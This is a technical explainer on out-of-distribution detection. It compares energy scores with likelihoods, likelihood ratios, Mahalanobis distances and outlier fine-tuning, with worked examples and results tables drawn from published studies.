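Energy, softmax confidence and the max logit all come from the same logits, so a user can compare them before choosing one. This requires some OOD images, and the ones available will rarely match those the system later receives, but they may still be good enough for choosing a score. On Eva, Shijo and colleagues found that much the same positions among the sorted logits were useful whichever OOD set they tested, which suggests that the choice depends more on the network than on the OOD images. The FPR95 measured on the available images is a much poorer guide to performance in use, since the best figure for a single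 network ranged from 1.2% to 65.0% depending on the images.

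## How does energy compare with likelihoods and likelihood ratios?

A more direct way to find improbable inputs is to train a generative model to learn the density of the training data without class labels, then flag inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, and it assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own photographs.

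### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihoods

Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Glow trained on | Test images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
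|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value gives the average SVHN house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of the average CIFAR-10 photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five Glow models didn't remove it, and neither would stopping the training early. But a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

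Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but those of SVHN vary less. In one dimension, if two distributions $q$ and $p$ have the same mean, and $h$ is the second derivative of the model's log density there, the average log-likelihoods differ by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h \left(\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2\right)$$

Near a peak, $h$ is negative, so the distribution with the smaller variance gets the higher average likelihood. This fits another result in the paper, that moving every pixel towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood. The calculation is approximate, and for Glow it uses a simplified version of the model.

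A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that samples usually fall outside the region of highest density. If images consisted of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, the densest point would be all zeros, but nearly every sample would lie about 55 units from it. On this view, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, objected that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The all-zero point has a very unusual length, but its numbers have the expected average, 0.

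Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to the simplicity of the images. When they replaced random noise with increasingly large blocks of uniform colour, the likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its size after lossless compression was between −0.90 and −0.96. Used as a detector for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, file size had an AUROC of 0.08, the same as Glow's likelihood. They also tried a simple typicality test, which flags any input whose likelihood is far from the average. With Glow, its AUROC was 0.85 on SVHN but only 0.46 on the faces in CelebA.

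### What a likelihood ratio adds

A likelihood measures how probable an input is under the training distribution, but takes no account of what else could have produced it. A likelihood ratio compares the two:

$$R(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, seeing $x$ multiplies the odds that the input is ID by $e^{R(x)}$. If both densities are correct, no score accepts fewer OOD inputs than $R(x)$ at the same false-alarm rate (the Neyman-Pearson lemma).

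Li and colleagues use an example with one number per input. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and OOD inputs follow $N(2,1)$. The constants in the two densities cancel, which leaves

$$R(x) = \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} - \frac{x^2}{2} = 2 - 2x$$

Suppose each detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The density detector then accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96, and the ratio detector accepts all values below 1.64.

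| Input | Density detector | Log ratio | Ratio detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | flags | 8 | accepts |
| 1.8 | accepts | −1.6 | flags |

Only about 0.3% of ID inputs lie as far from 0 as −3. But an input of −3 is nearly 3,000 times as probable under the training distribution as under the alternative, so its likelihood ratio strongly favors ID. An input of 1.8 is less unusual among ID inputs, but it is five times as probable under the alternative. Over all inputs, the ratio has an FPR95 of 36% and an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 48% and 0.86 for the density.

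These figures hold only if the OOD inputs follow $N(2,1)$. If they follow $N(-2,1)$ instead, the ratio detector accepts more than 99.9% of them and its AUROC falls to 0.08. The density detector does as well as before, because it gives $x$ and $-x$ the same score. A likelihood ratio is therefore optimal only for the OOD distribution used to build it, and it can do far worse than a plain density when that distribution is wrong.

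Ranking inputs by $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ alone also implicitly assumes an alternative distribution. It gives the same order as ranking them by a ratio with a constant denominator, as if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible values. Whether a spread is even depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. If we record brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, the densities change and the ranking can change too. A ratio of two densities stays the same, because the new scale multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

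### A background model and a file compressor

Nobody has samples of everything that might be OOD, so a practical ratio needs a substitute for $p_{\text{OOD}}$. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make one from corrupted training data. They assume that an input consists of a background, such as the black area around a shirt, and a semantic part, such as the shirt, and that the two are independent. They then train two generative models of the same design, one on the training data and the other on copies in which random values replace some of the pixels, typically 10% to 30%.

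The corruption destroys shapes but leaves much of the background's overall character, so both models should assign the background about the same likelihood. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other then cancels the background and leaves the semantic part $x_S$:

$$\log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x) \approx \log p_{\theta}(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the first model and $\theta_0$ for the background model. Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on two pairs of image sets and on DNA. The in-distribution DNA came from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011, and the OOD DNA came from 60 groups discovered from 2016 onward, all cut into 250-letter pieces. The figures are AUROC.

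| Training data and OOD inputs | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Known bacteria, new bacteria | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The likelihood of a piece of DNA depended heavily on the proportion of its letters that were G or C, which varies widely among both known and new bacteria. The likelihood ratio hardly depended on this proportion, but the new bacteria were still hard to detect, partly because they are scattered among the known ones on the evolutionary tree.

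Detection depends heavily on the amount of corruption. Ren and colleagues chose the amount for FashionMNIST using NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. Across nine settings, AUROC on those letters ranged from 0.36 to 0.80. The best setting did much better on digits, reaching 0.99. When they tuned on slightly corrupted clothing images instead of letters, AUROC on the digits was still 0.96.

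Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a file compressor as the alternative. A compressor encodes images of every kind, and a code of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$. With both quantities in bits per dimension, and the sign chosen so that familiar images score high, the log ratio is

$$R(x) = L(x) - \left[-\log_2 p(x)\right]$$

This is the number of bits that the generative model saves over the compressor. Suppose the compressor needs 4.5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.7 for a house number, while the model needs 3.5 and 2.4. The house number still has the higher likelihood, but the model saves only 0.3 bits on it, compared with 1.0 on the photograph.

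With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, this correction raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.08 to 0.95. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.74. With PixelCNN++, a model that predicts pixels one after another, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.54 against CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.64 to 0.59 against Tiny ImageNet. The correction removes the effect of complexity, so it helps little when detection fails for other reasons.

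Results also depend on the compressor. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.84 with PNG and 0.49 with JPEG2000. All three reproduce an image exactly, but they assign different code lengths, so each amounts to a different alternative in the likelihood ratio. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, because complexity strongly affects their likelihoods as well.

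### When a better density model detects worse

The Gaussian example shows why better generative models may still need these corrections. Suppose we model the ID data as $N(\mu, 1)$ and rank inputs by their density under the model. The correct model has $\mu = 0$, but Li and colleagues point out that detection is best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity. Such a model fits the training data very badly, but it ranks inputs by how far left they lie, just as the likelihood ratio does.

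They found the same conflict in real networks. In one experiment, they modelled the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance, which describes how the features vary together, with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. At each step, the model fitted ID data worse but became better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

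In another experiment, they trained RealNVP generative models of several sizes on the faces in CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The models with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected OOD images poorly. Detection improved as the likelihoods rose, then got worse again, so fitting the data better doesn't always improve detection.

Modern image generators have the problem too. Li and colleagues scored images with a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its training loss to approximate the likelihood. This score did reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noised texture images accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset.

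One problem is that a density reflects distinctions that don't matter for detection. Li and colleagues imagine training data in which half the pictures are dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, spread evenly over ten. If OOD means any other animal, dogs and cats are equally in-distribution. But a model that learns the breeds will assign a typical dog about one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat.

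### Mahalanobis scores and their relation to energy

Working with a classifier's features removes some of this irrelevant detail. The Mahalanobis score is the best-known density-based score for features:

$$M(z) = \max_k \left[-(z - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)\right]$$

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes how to estimate the parts of $M(z)$. The mean $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the training examples in class $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how examples vary around their own class's mean, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary a lot. If the features in each class are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, $M(z)$ is twice the log density under the nearest class, plus a constant.

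Under the same assumption, the energy score turns out to be a likelihood ratio. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of inputs in class $k$. Bayes' rule then gives a softmax classifier with the linear logits

$$f_k = \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

Each class's density equals $e^{f_k}/\pi_k$ times the density of a Gaussian centred on zero. Weighting the classes by $\pi_k$ and adding them up gives

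$$S(z) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} = \log \frac{p(z)}{N(z;\, 0, \Sigma)}$$

The alternative in the denominator is a cluster of inputs whose features scatter around zero. These inputs resemble the unfamiliar images in the familiarity hypothesis, which activate few learned features. This case is idealised, because a trained network's logits can all shift by the same amount without changing the loss, so they needn't match the ones used here. But it shows that energy and density can rank inputs differently even when the features are perfectly Gaussian.

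Suppose there is one feature, with two equally common classes centred at −3 and 3 and a variance of 1.

| Feature value | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (centre of a class) | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0 (between the classes) | −4.5 | −9 |
| 10 (far beyond a class) | 24.8 | −49 |

Both scores are low between the classes. At 10, the Mahalanobis score is very low, but the energy score is far higher than at the centre of a class. ReAct addresses this weakness by clipping extreme activations.

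The Mahalanobis score's results vary widely. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the score's inventors had reported 0.99. One likely reason is that Ren and colleagues used only the last layer. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) points out that the original method combines several layers and needs OOD examples to choose their weights.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) finds that plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. Its fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, is another likelihood ratio. It fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. Directions that don't distinguish the classes add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions largely cancel. The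 method needs no retraining or OOD data.

Li and colleagues found that this helped ResNets but either made little difference to vision transformers or made them worse. They then used the OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep in the plain Mahalanobis score, which raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD lowered AUROC on Textures and iNaturalist, so the best distance, like the best likelihood ratio, depends on the OOD inputs.

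*Mahalanobis++* (2025) makes a simpler change and scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the score. Without this step, the Mahalanobis score depends strongly on vector length, and OOD inputs with short feature vectors can escape detection. The energy score tends to catch these inputs because short vectors give small logits. After scaling, the features fit the Gaussian assumption better, and detection improved consistently across the architectures and training methods in the paper's tests.

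### Fine-tuned and pretrained language models

For text, a likelihood ratio can use existing models without further training. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) scores an input by the ratio of its likelihoods under a language model fine-tuned on ID text and the pretrained model it came from. The pretrained model serves as the alternative because it has seen many kinds of text.

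Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model on medical questions. A long medical question might have a log-likelihood of −80 under the fine-tuned model and −110 under the pretrained one. A short question about football might have −35 and −30. The football question has the higher likelihood under the fine-tuned model because it is shorter and uses common words. The log ratio is 30 for the medical question and −5 for the football question, so the medical question correctly scores as more in-distribution. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use this ratio to detect OOD questions put to question-answering systems.

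Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measures distances between the features of a pretrained language model and reports near-perfect detection of text from other domains. With newsgroup posts as the ID data and RTE, a collection of sentence pairs, as the OOD data, the method's FPR95 was 0%. Text from another domain differs from the ID data in style as well as subject, so detecting it is easier than telling apart two topics within one domain.

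### Data, cost and accuracy

The methods differ in what they need and in the alternative they assume.

| Score | Data needed | Computation beyond the classifier | Assumed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Labelled ID data | One sum over the logits | Not specified |
| Likelihood | Unlabelled ID data | One generative model | Inputs spread evenly |
| Ratio to a background model | Unlabelled ID data, and real or simulated OOD data for tuning | Two generative models | Corrupted training data |
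| Ratio to a compressor | Unlabelled ID data | One generative model and a compressor | Images in general |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled ID data | Class means and a covariance matrix | Features spread evenly |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled ID data | A second mean and covariance matrix | Features without class structure |
| Language-model ratio | ID text for fine-tuning | Two language models | Text in general |

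For a team that already has a classifier, energy takes by far the least computation. Training a generative model for images the size of CIFAR-10's took Serrà and colleagues some hours on one graphics processor, and each image then has to pass through that model as well as the classifier. The generative methods are more attractive when there are no labels, because there are then no logits from which to compute energy.

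Accuracy is harder to compare because neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed later. The AUROC figures below all use CIFAR-10 as the training set, but they come from separate studies with different networks.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary classifier | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood, Glow | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
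| Ratio to a compressor, Glow | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Ratio to a compressor, PixelCNN++ | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Ratio to a background model, PixelCNN++ | 0.93 | not reported | not reported |

Energy does much better than plain likelihood on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100, and the choice of network is unlikely to explain so large a gap. How energy compares with likelihood ratios depends on the OOD set. The ratios do about as well as energy or better on SVHN and faces, which differ from CIFAR-10 in style. Energy does clearly better on CIFAR-100, where the photographs look much the same and only the classes differ, probably because the network learned from class labels which features matter.

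Energy and the likelihood ratio can be compared indirectly through softmax confidence, which Ren and colleagues tested on the same data as their ratio. The ratio beat softmax confidence by 2 percentage points of AUROC on SVHN, 12 on the bacterial DNA and 26 on FashionMNIST. Replacing softmax confidence with energy changes AUROC by only a few points in most image tests, which could close the SVHN gap but probably not the other two. This is a guess, because nobody has shown that energy gains the same amount on DNA.

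Direct comparisons with Mahalanobis scores have had mixed results. The max logit, which behaves much like energy, did far better than the Mahalanobis method on CIFAR-10, but a version of the Mahalanobis score beat energy on Fi-ImageNet-1k with DINOv3-7B.

A likelihood ratio is most likely to be worth the extra work when a team can describe the OOD inputs it expects. For example, a laboratory that sequences bacteria knows that most OOD inputs will be other bacteria or contamination from the host, so it can choose the ratio's alternative distribution to match. If the team has examples of such inputs, it can also train the classifier on them.

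## What does training on example outliers add?

Ordinary training never directly pushes the energy scores of unfamiliar inputs down. Liu and colleagues do so with a second method, energy fine-tuning, which continues training a finished classifier on its usual labelled images together with a large set of unlabelled images of other things, the outliers. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and adds two penalties on energy:

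$$L = -\log p_y(x_{\text{in}}) + \lambda \left[ \max\left(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}}\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}})\right)^2 \right]$$

The first penalty applies when an ID image has an energy above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second when an outlier has an energy below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. Each is a squared hinge, so it is zero until the energy crosses the margin and then grows with the square of the distance past it. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 and −5, so training pushes the energies of ID images below −23 and those of outliers above −5.

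Suppose an ID image and an outlier start with energies of −11.19 and −7.11, the same as the two pictures at the beginning of this article.

| Image | Energy | Margin | Distance on the wrong side | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −11.19 | −23 | 11.81 | 139.5 |
| Outlier | −7.11 | −5 | 2.11 | 4.5 |

The penalties add up to 144, or 14.4 after multiplying by 0.1. Cross-entropy is close to 0 for an ID image that the network classifies correctly with near-certainty, so the energy penalties make up most of the loss at first. Adding 11.81 to every logit of the ID image and subtracting 2.11 from every logit of the outlier would remove the penalties without changing the cross-entropy.

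The main text of the 2020 paper lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for $m_{\text{in}}$ and values from −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. The two lists must have been swapped, because with $m_{\text{in}} = -5$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -23$, both penalties in the example would be zero and the network would learn nothing from them. The paper's appendix correctly gives $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ for CIFAR-10, and $m_{\text{in}} = -27$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ for CIFAR-100.

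Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on outliers and then uses softmax confidence as the score. Its penalty for an outlier is the average of $-\log p_j$ over the classes. Since $\log p_j = f_j - S$, this equals

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j(x) = S(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x)$$

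Outlier Exposure lowers an outlier's energy score relative to its mean logit, while energy fine-tuning lowers the score itself. An outlier with logits (20, 20, 20) already minimizes the Outlier Exposure loss, even though its energy score is 21.1. Energy fine-tuning barely penalizes an outlier with logits (5, −3, −4), whose softmax confidence is 99.95%. Each method therefore needs its own score at test time.

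### Results with 80 Million Tiny Images

The outliers in the 2020 experiments came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection scraped from the web. Fine-tuning took ten passes through the training data, or about six minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives FPR95.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning |
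|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.9% | 5.3% | 61.1% | 57.0% |
| SVHN | 4.4% | 1.0% | 65.9% | 29.0% |
| Places365 | 19.1% | 9.0% | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| LSUN-Crop | 2.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| LSUN-Resize | 5.6% | 1.3% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| iSUN | 6.3% | 1.6% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Average | 8.53% | 3.32% | 58.10% | 47.55% |

Without fine-tuning, the energy score's FPR95 averaged 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, so energy fine-tuning and Outlier Exposure both helped a lot. On CIFAR-100, more than half of energy fine-tuning's lead over Outlier Exposure came from SVHN. Over the other five sets, energy fine-tuning averaged 51.3% and Outlier Exposure averaged 56.5%. On the original CIFAR-100 network, a Mahalanobis score, which makes better use of the features, had an FPR95 of 21.2% on LSUN-Resize and 26.1% on iSUN, far below both methods in the table. All the fine-tuning figures come from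 a single training run.

The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images rather than from any of the test sets, but a collection this broad probably contains similar rooms, landscapes, lettering and patterned surfaces. Both CIFAR datasets are labelled samples of the same collection. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves, but the remaining pictures still share their style. Fine-tuning raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.87 to 0.94. Because the network had trained on images very similar to CIFAR-100, this gain is weaker evidence of success on hard near-OOD inputs.

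### A likelihood ratio against the chosen outliers

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what energy fine-tuning would produce if it minimised its loss perfectly. Let $q$ be the probability that an image $x$ comes from the ID data rather than from the training outliers. If its energy $E$ lies between the margins, the expected penalty is

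$$q\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1 - q)\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $E$ to zero gives $E = q\, m_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\, m_{\text{out}}$. The optimal energy is an average of the two margins, weighted by how likely each source is. The energy score is then

$$S(x) = -m_{\text{out}} + q\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

For the CIFAR-10 margins, this is $5 + 18q$. Cross-entropy doesn't change this value, because the network can reach it by adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the class probabilities at their best values.

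The loss gives the ID data and the outliers equal weight, so Bayes' rule turns $q$ into a function of the log-likelihood ratio $R(x) = \log [p_{\text{ID}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)]$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R(x)}}$$

$q$ and the score both increase with the likelihood ratio, so the fine-tuned energy score ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does. The alternative distribution in that ratio is the distribution of the outliers the developers chose. In the earlier example with one number per input, ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, the training outliers follow $N(2,1)$, and $R(x) = 2 - 2x$.

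| Input | Log ratio | q | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −1.6 | 0.17 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 20.9 |
| −6 | 14 | 0.999999 | 23.0 |

Only about one ID input in a billion is −6 or lower, yet −6 gets almost the highest possible score because it is even rarer among the training outliers. So after perfect fine-tuning, the score doesn't track the density that Liu and colleagues used to justify it.

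The theorem describes an ideal limit that real training may never reach, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a network's built-in tendencies also affect the result. Because $q$ is undefined for images that neither source produces, they advise choosing outliers that cover every possible input. Uniform random noise covers every input, but the network learns very little from it. A network they trained to tell CIFAR-10 from such noise had a perfect AUROC on noise but averaged 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on seven other test sets.

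They also derived the score that Outlier Exposure converges to:

$$q \left[ \max_y p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K} \right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ given that the image is ID. The score is high only if the image looks ID and the classifier gives one class a high probability. With ten classes and $q = 0.9$, the score is 0.90 for an image whose top class has probability 0.99 and 0.46 for one whose top class has probability 0.5, while the optimal energy score is 21.2 for both.

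Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a perfect classifier gives all countries equal probability for that side. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for them too, so its score can't separate the chips from the common side of a coin. Energy fine-tuning can separate them because its score depends only on $q$.

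### When new inputs differ from the outliers

Relying on $q$ alone is a disadvantage when the OOD inputs differ from the training outliers. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after other researchers pointed out offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a large collection of ordinary photographs, as the outliers in their main comparison. They included a classifier with an extra class for outliers and scored it in two ways, by the probability that the image is ID at all and by the largest probability of any ID class. The figures are FPR95.

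| Method | CIFAR-10 network on OpenImages | CIFAR-10 network on SVHN | CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 80.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1.4% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 92.8% |
| Extra class, probability of ID | 0.1% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, largest ID class | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 84.5% |
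| Outlier Exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 84.6% |

All four outlier methods detected new OpenImages pictures almost perfectly and did well on house numbers. On the near-OOD pairs in the last two columns, energy fine-tuning did worse than ordinary softmax confidence with no outlier training. So did the extra class when its score was the probability of ID, which also estimates $q$. The two scores that use the classifier's certainty did better. The CIFAR-100 network's 92.8% is barely better than chance.

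Photographic style probably explains much of this. OpenImages pictures come from another source and had to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, so a network can tell them from CIFAR photographs without learning what either shows. That doesn't help it tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because the two share a style. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise warn that outlier training can make a network respond to low-level differences between datasets and ignore their content.

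In a much smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, plus an extra "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, using a language model to measure how similar the class names were. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID class porcupine than to cups or skyscrapers. This agrees with the theorem, but in practice people would use far more than two outlier classes, so the experiment shows the mechanism more than the likely error rate. Li and colleagues argue that an extra class works only if the training outliers represent those the system will meet, which is often unrealistic, as in autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar input may be different.

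The choice of outliers had a large effect in a small experiment in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024). The ID data were handwritten Japanese characters and the OOD inputs were MNIST digits. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.914. Fine-tuning instead with EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that closely resemble the digits, raised it to 0.998.

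### The effect on accuracy

Unlike a post hoc score, fine-tuning changes the classifier, so it can affect accuracy. The effect was negligible in the 2020 experiments, where the error rate fell from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. With OpenImages as the outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that energy fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100, while Outlier Exposure left both almost unchanged.

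Training on outliers can reduce accuracy more on shifted images than on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure and tested them under covariate shift, including on two other photograph collections with the same classes and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%, although it improved detection on most sets with new classes. MNIST was an exception, perhaps because its digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

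Outlier Exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a wide range of images, and this uncertainty can spread to unusual pictures of known classes. Energy fine-tuning doesn't train the network to give equal class probabilities, so it might damage predictions on those pictures less. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and the drop in accuracy that Bitterwolf and colleagues found is a reason for caution. The energy score could also fall on foggy pictures of known classes and cause false alarms, even if the predictions stayed correct.

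### Outliers made from the training images

A team without a suitable outlier set can make one by altering its own training images. Wu and colleagues rotate them, blur them, add noise, cut out patches, shuffle their parts or reduce them to edges, then fine-tune the network for ten passes with the altered images as outliers. In their test on handwritten characters, this reached an AUROC of 0.986, close to the 0.998 reached with EMNIST as the outlier set.

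They also object to the loss of Liu and colleagues. Lowering the energy of an ID image raises its modelled probability only if the normalising constant $Z$ stays fixed, and $Z$ changes as the weights change. When Wu and colleagues estimated it from a collection of test images, it fluctuated widely during fine-tuning. Their replacement depends only on the difference between the energies of an altered image and an ID image, in which $\log Z$ cancels:

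$$L_{\text{barrier}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{E(x_{\text{altered}}) - E(x_{\text{in}})}{\beta} \right)$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets its scale. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would push the energies the wrong way.)

The objection applies to reading the loss as a way to maximise likelihood. It doesn't apply to the theorem of Bitterwolf and colleagues, in which the loss estimates $q$ and $Z$ plays no part. The new loss has a similar optimum. Given one ID image and one altered image in unknown order, the log odds that $x$ is the ID image and $x'$ the altered one are $R(x) - R(x')$. The loss is lowest when the difference between their scores, divided by $\beta$, equals these log odds, so

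$$S(x) = \beta R(x) + \text{constant}$$

Both losses therefore produce the same ranking in the ideal case, so any difference between them must come from how training works in practice. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three runs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, average of six OOD sets | CIFAR-100, average of six OOD sets | CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.791 |
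| Altered images, two-margin loss | 0.962 | 0.833 | 0.774 |
| Altered images, difference loss | 0.963 | 0.880 | 0.752 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain comes from the altered images rather than the new loss. Rotation alone reached 0.958. On CIFAR-100, the new loss did better on average, but Wu and colleagues also used ten times the learning rate with it, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

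Both losses made the CIFAR-100 network worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images too closely. Larger networks didn't have this problem. With a ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised AUROC on this pair from 0.823 to 0.946.

Fine-tuning on altered images may also cause more false alarms in a system that should still classify such pictures, because it teaches the network to give a rotated or blurred truck a low score.

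### Familiar images among the outliers

Outliers collected from the web often include pictures of the ID classes, and removing them by hand takes a lot of work. The theorem shows when these pictures do harm. If they are a random sample of the ID data, all ID scores fall but the ideal ranking stays the same. If they come mostly from one class, that class's scores fall the most. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten equally common classes and 5% of the outlier set consists of ordinary dog photographs. A given dog photograph is then twice as probable under the ID data as under the outlier set, so $q$ is 2/3 and its ideal energy score is 17. Clear pictures of other classes still score close to 23, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs could flag many of the dog photographs.

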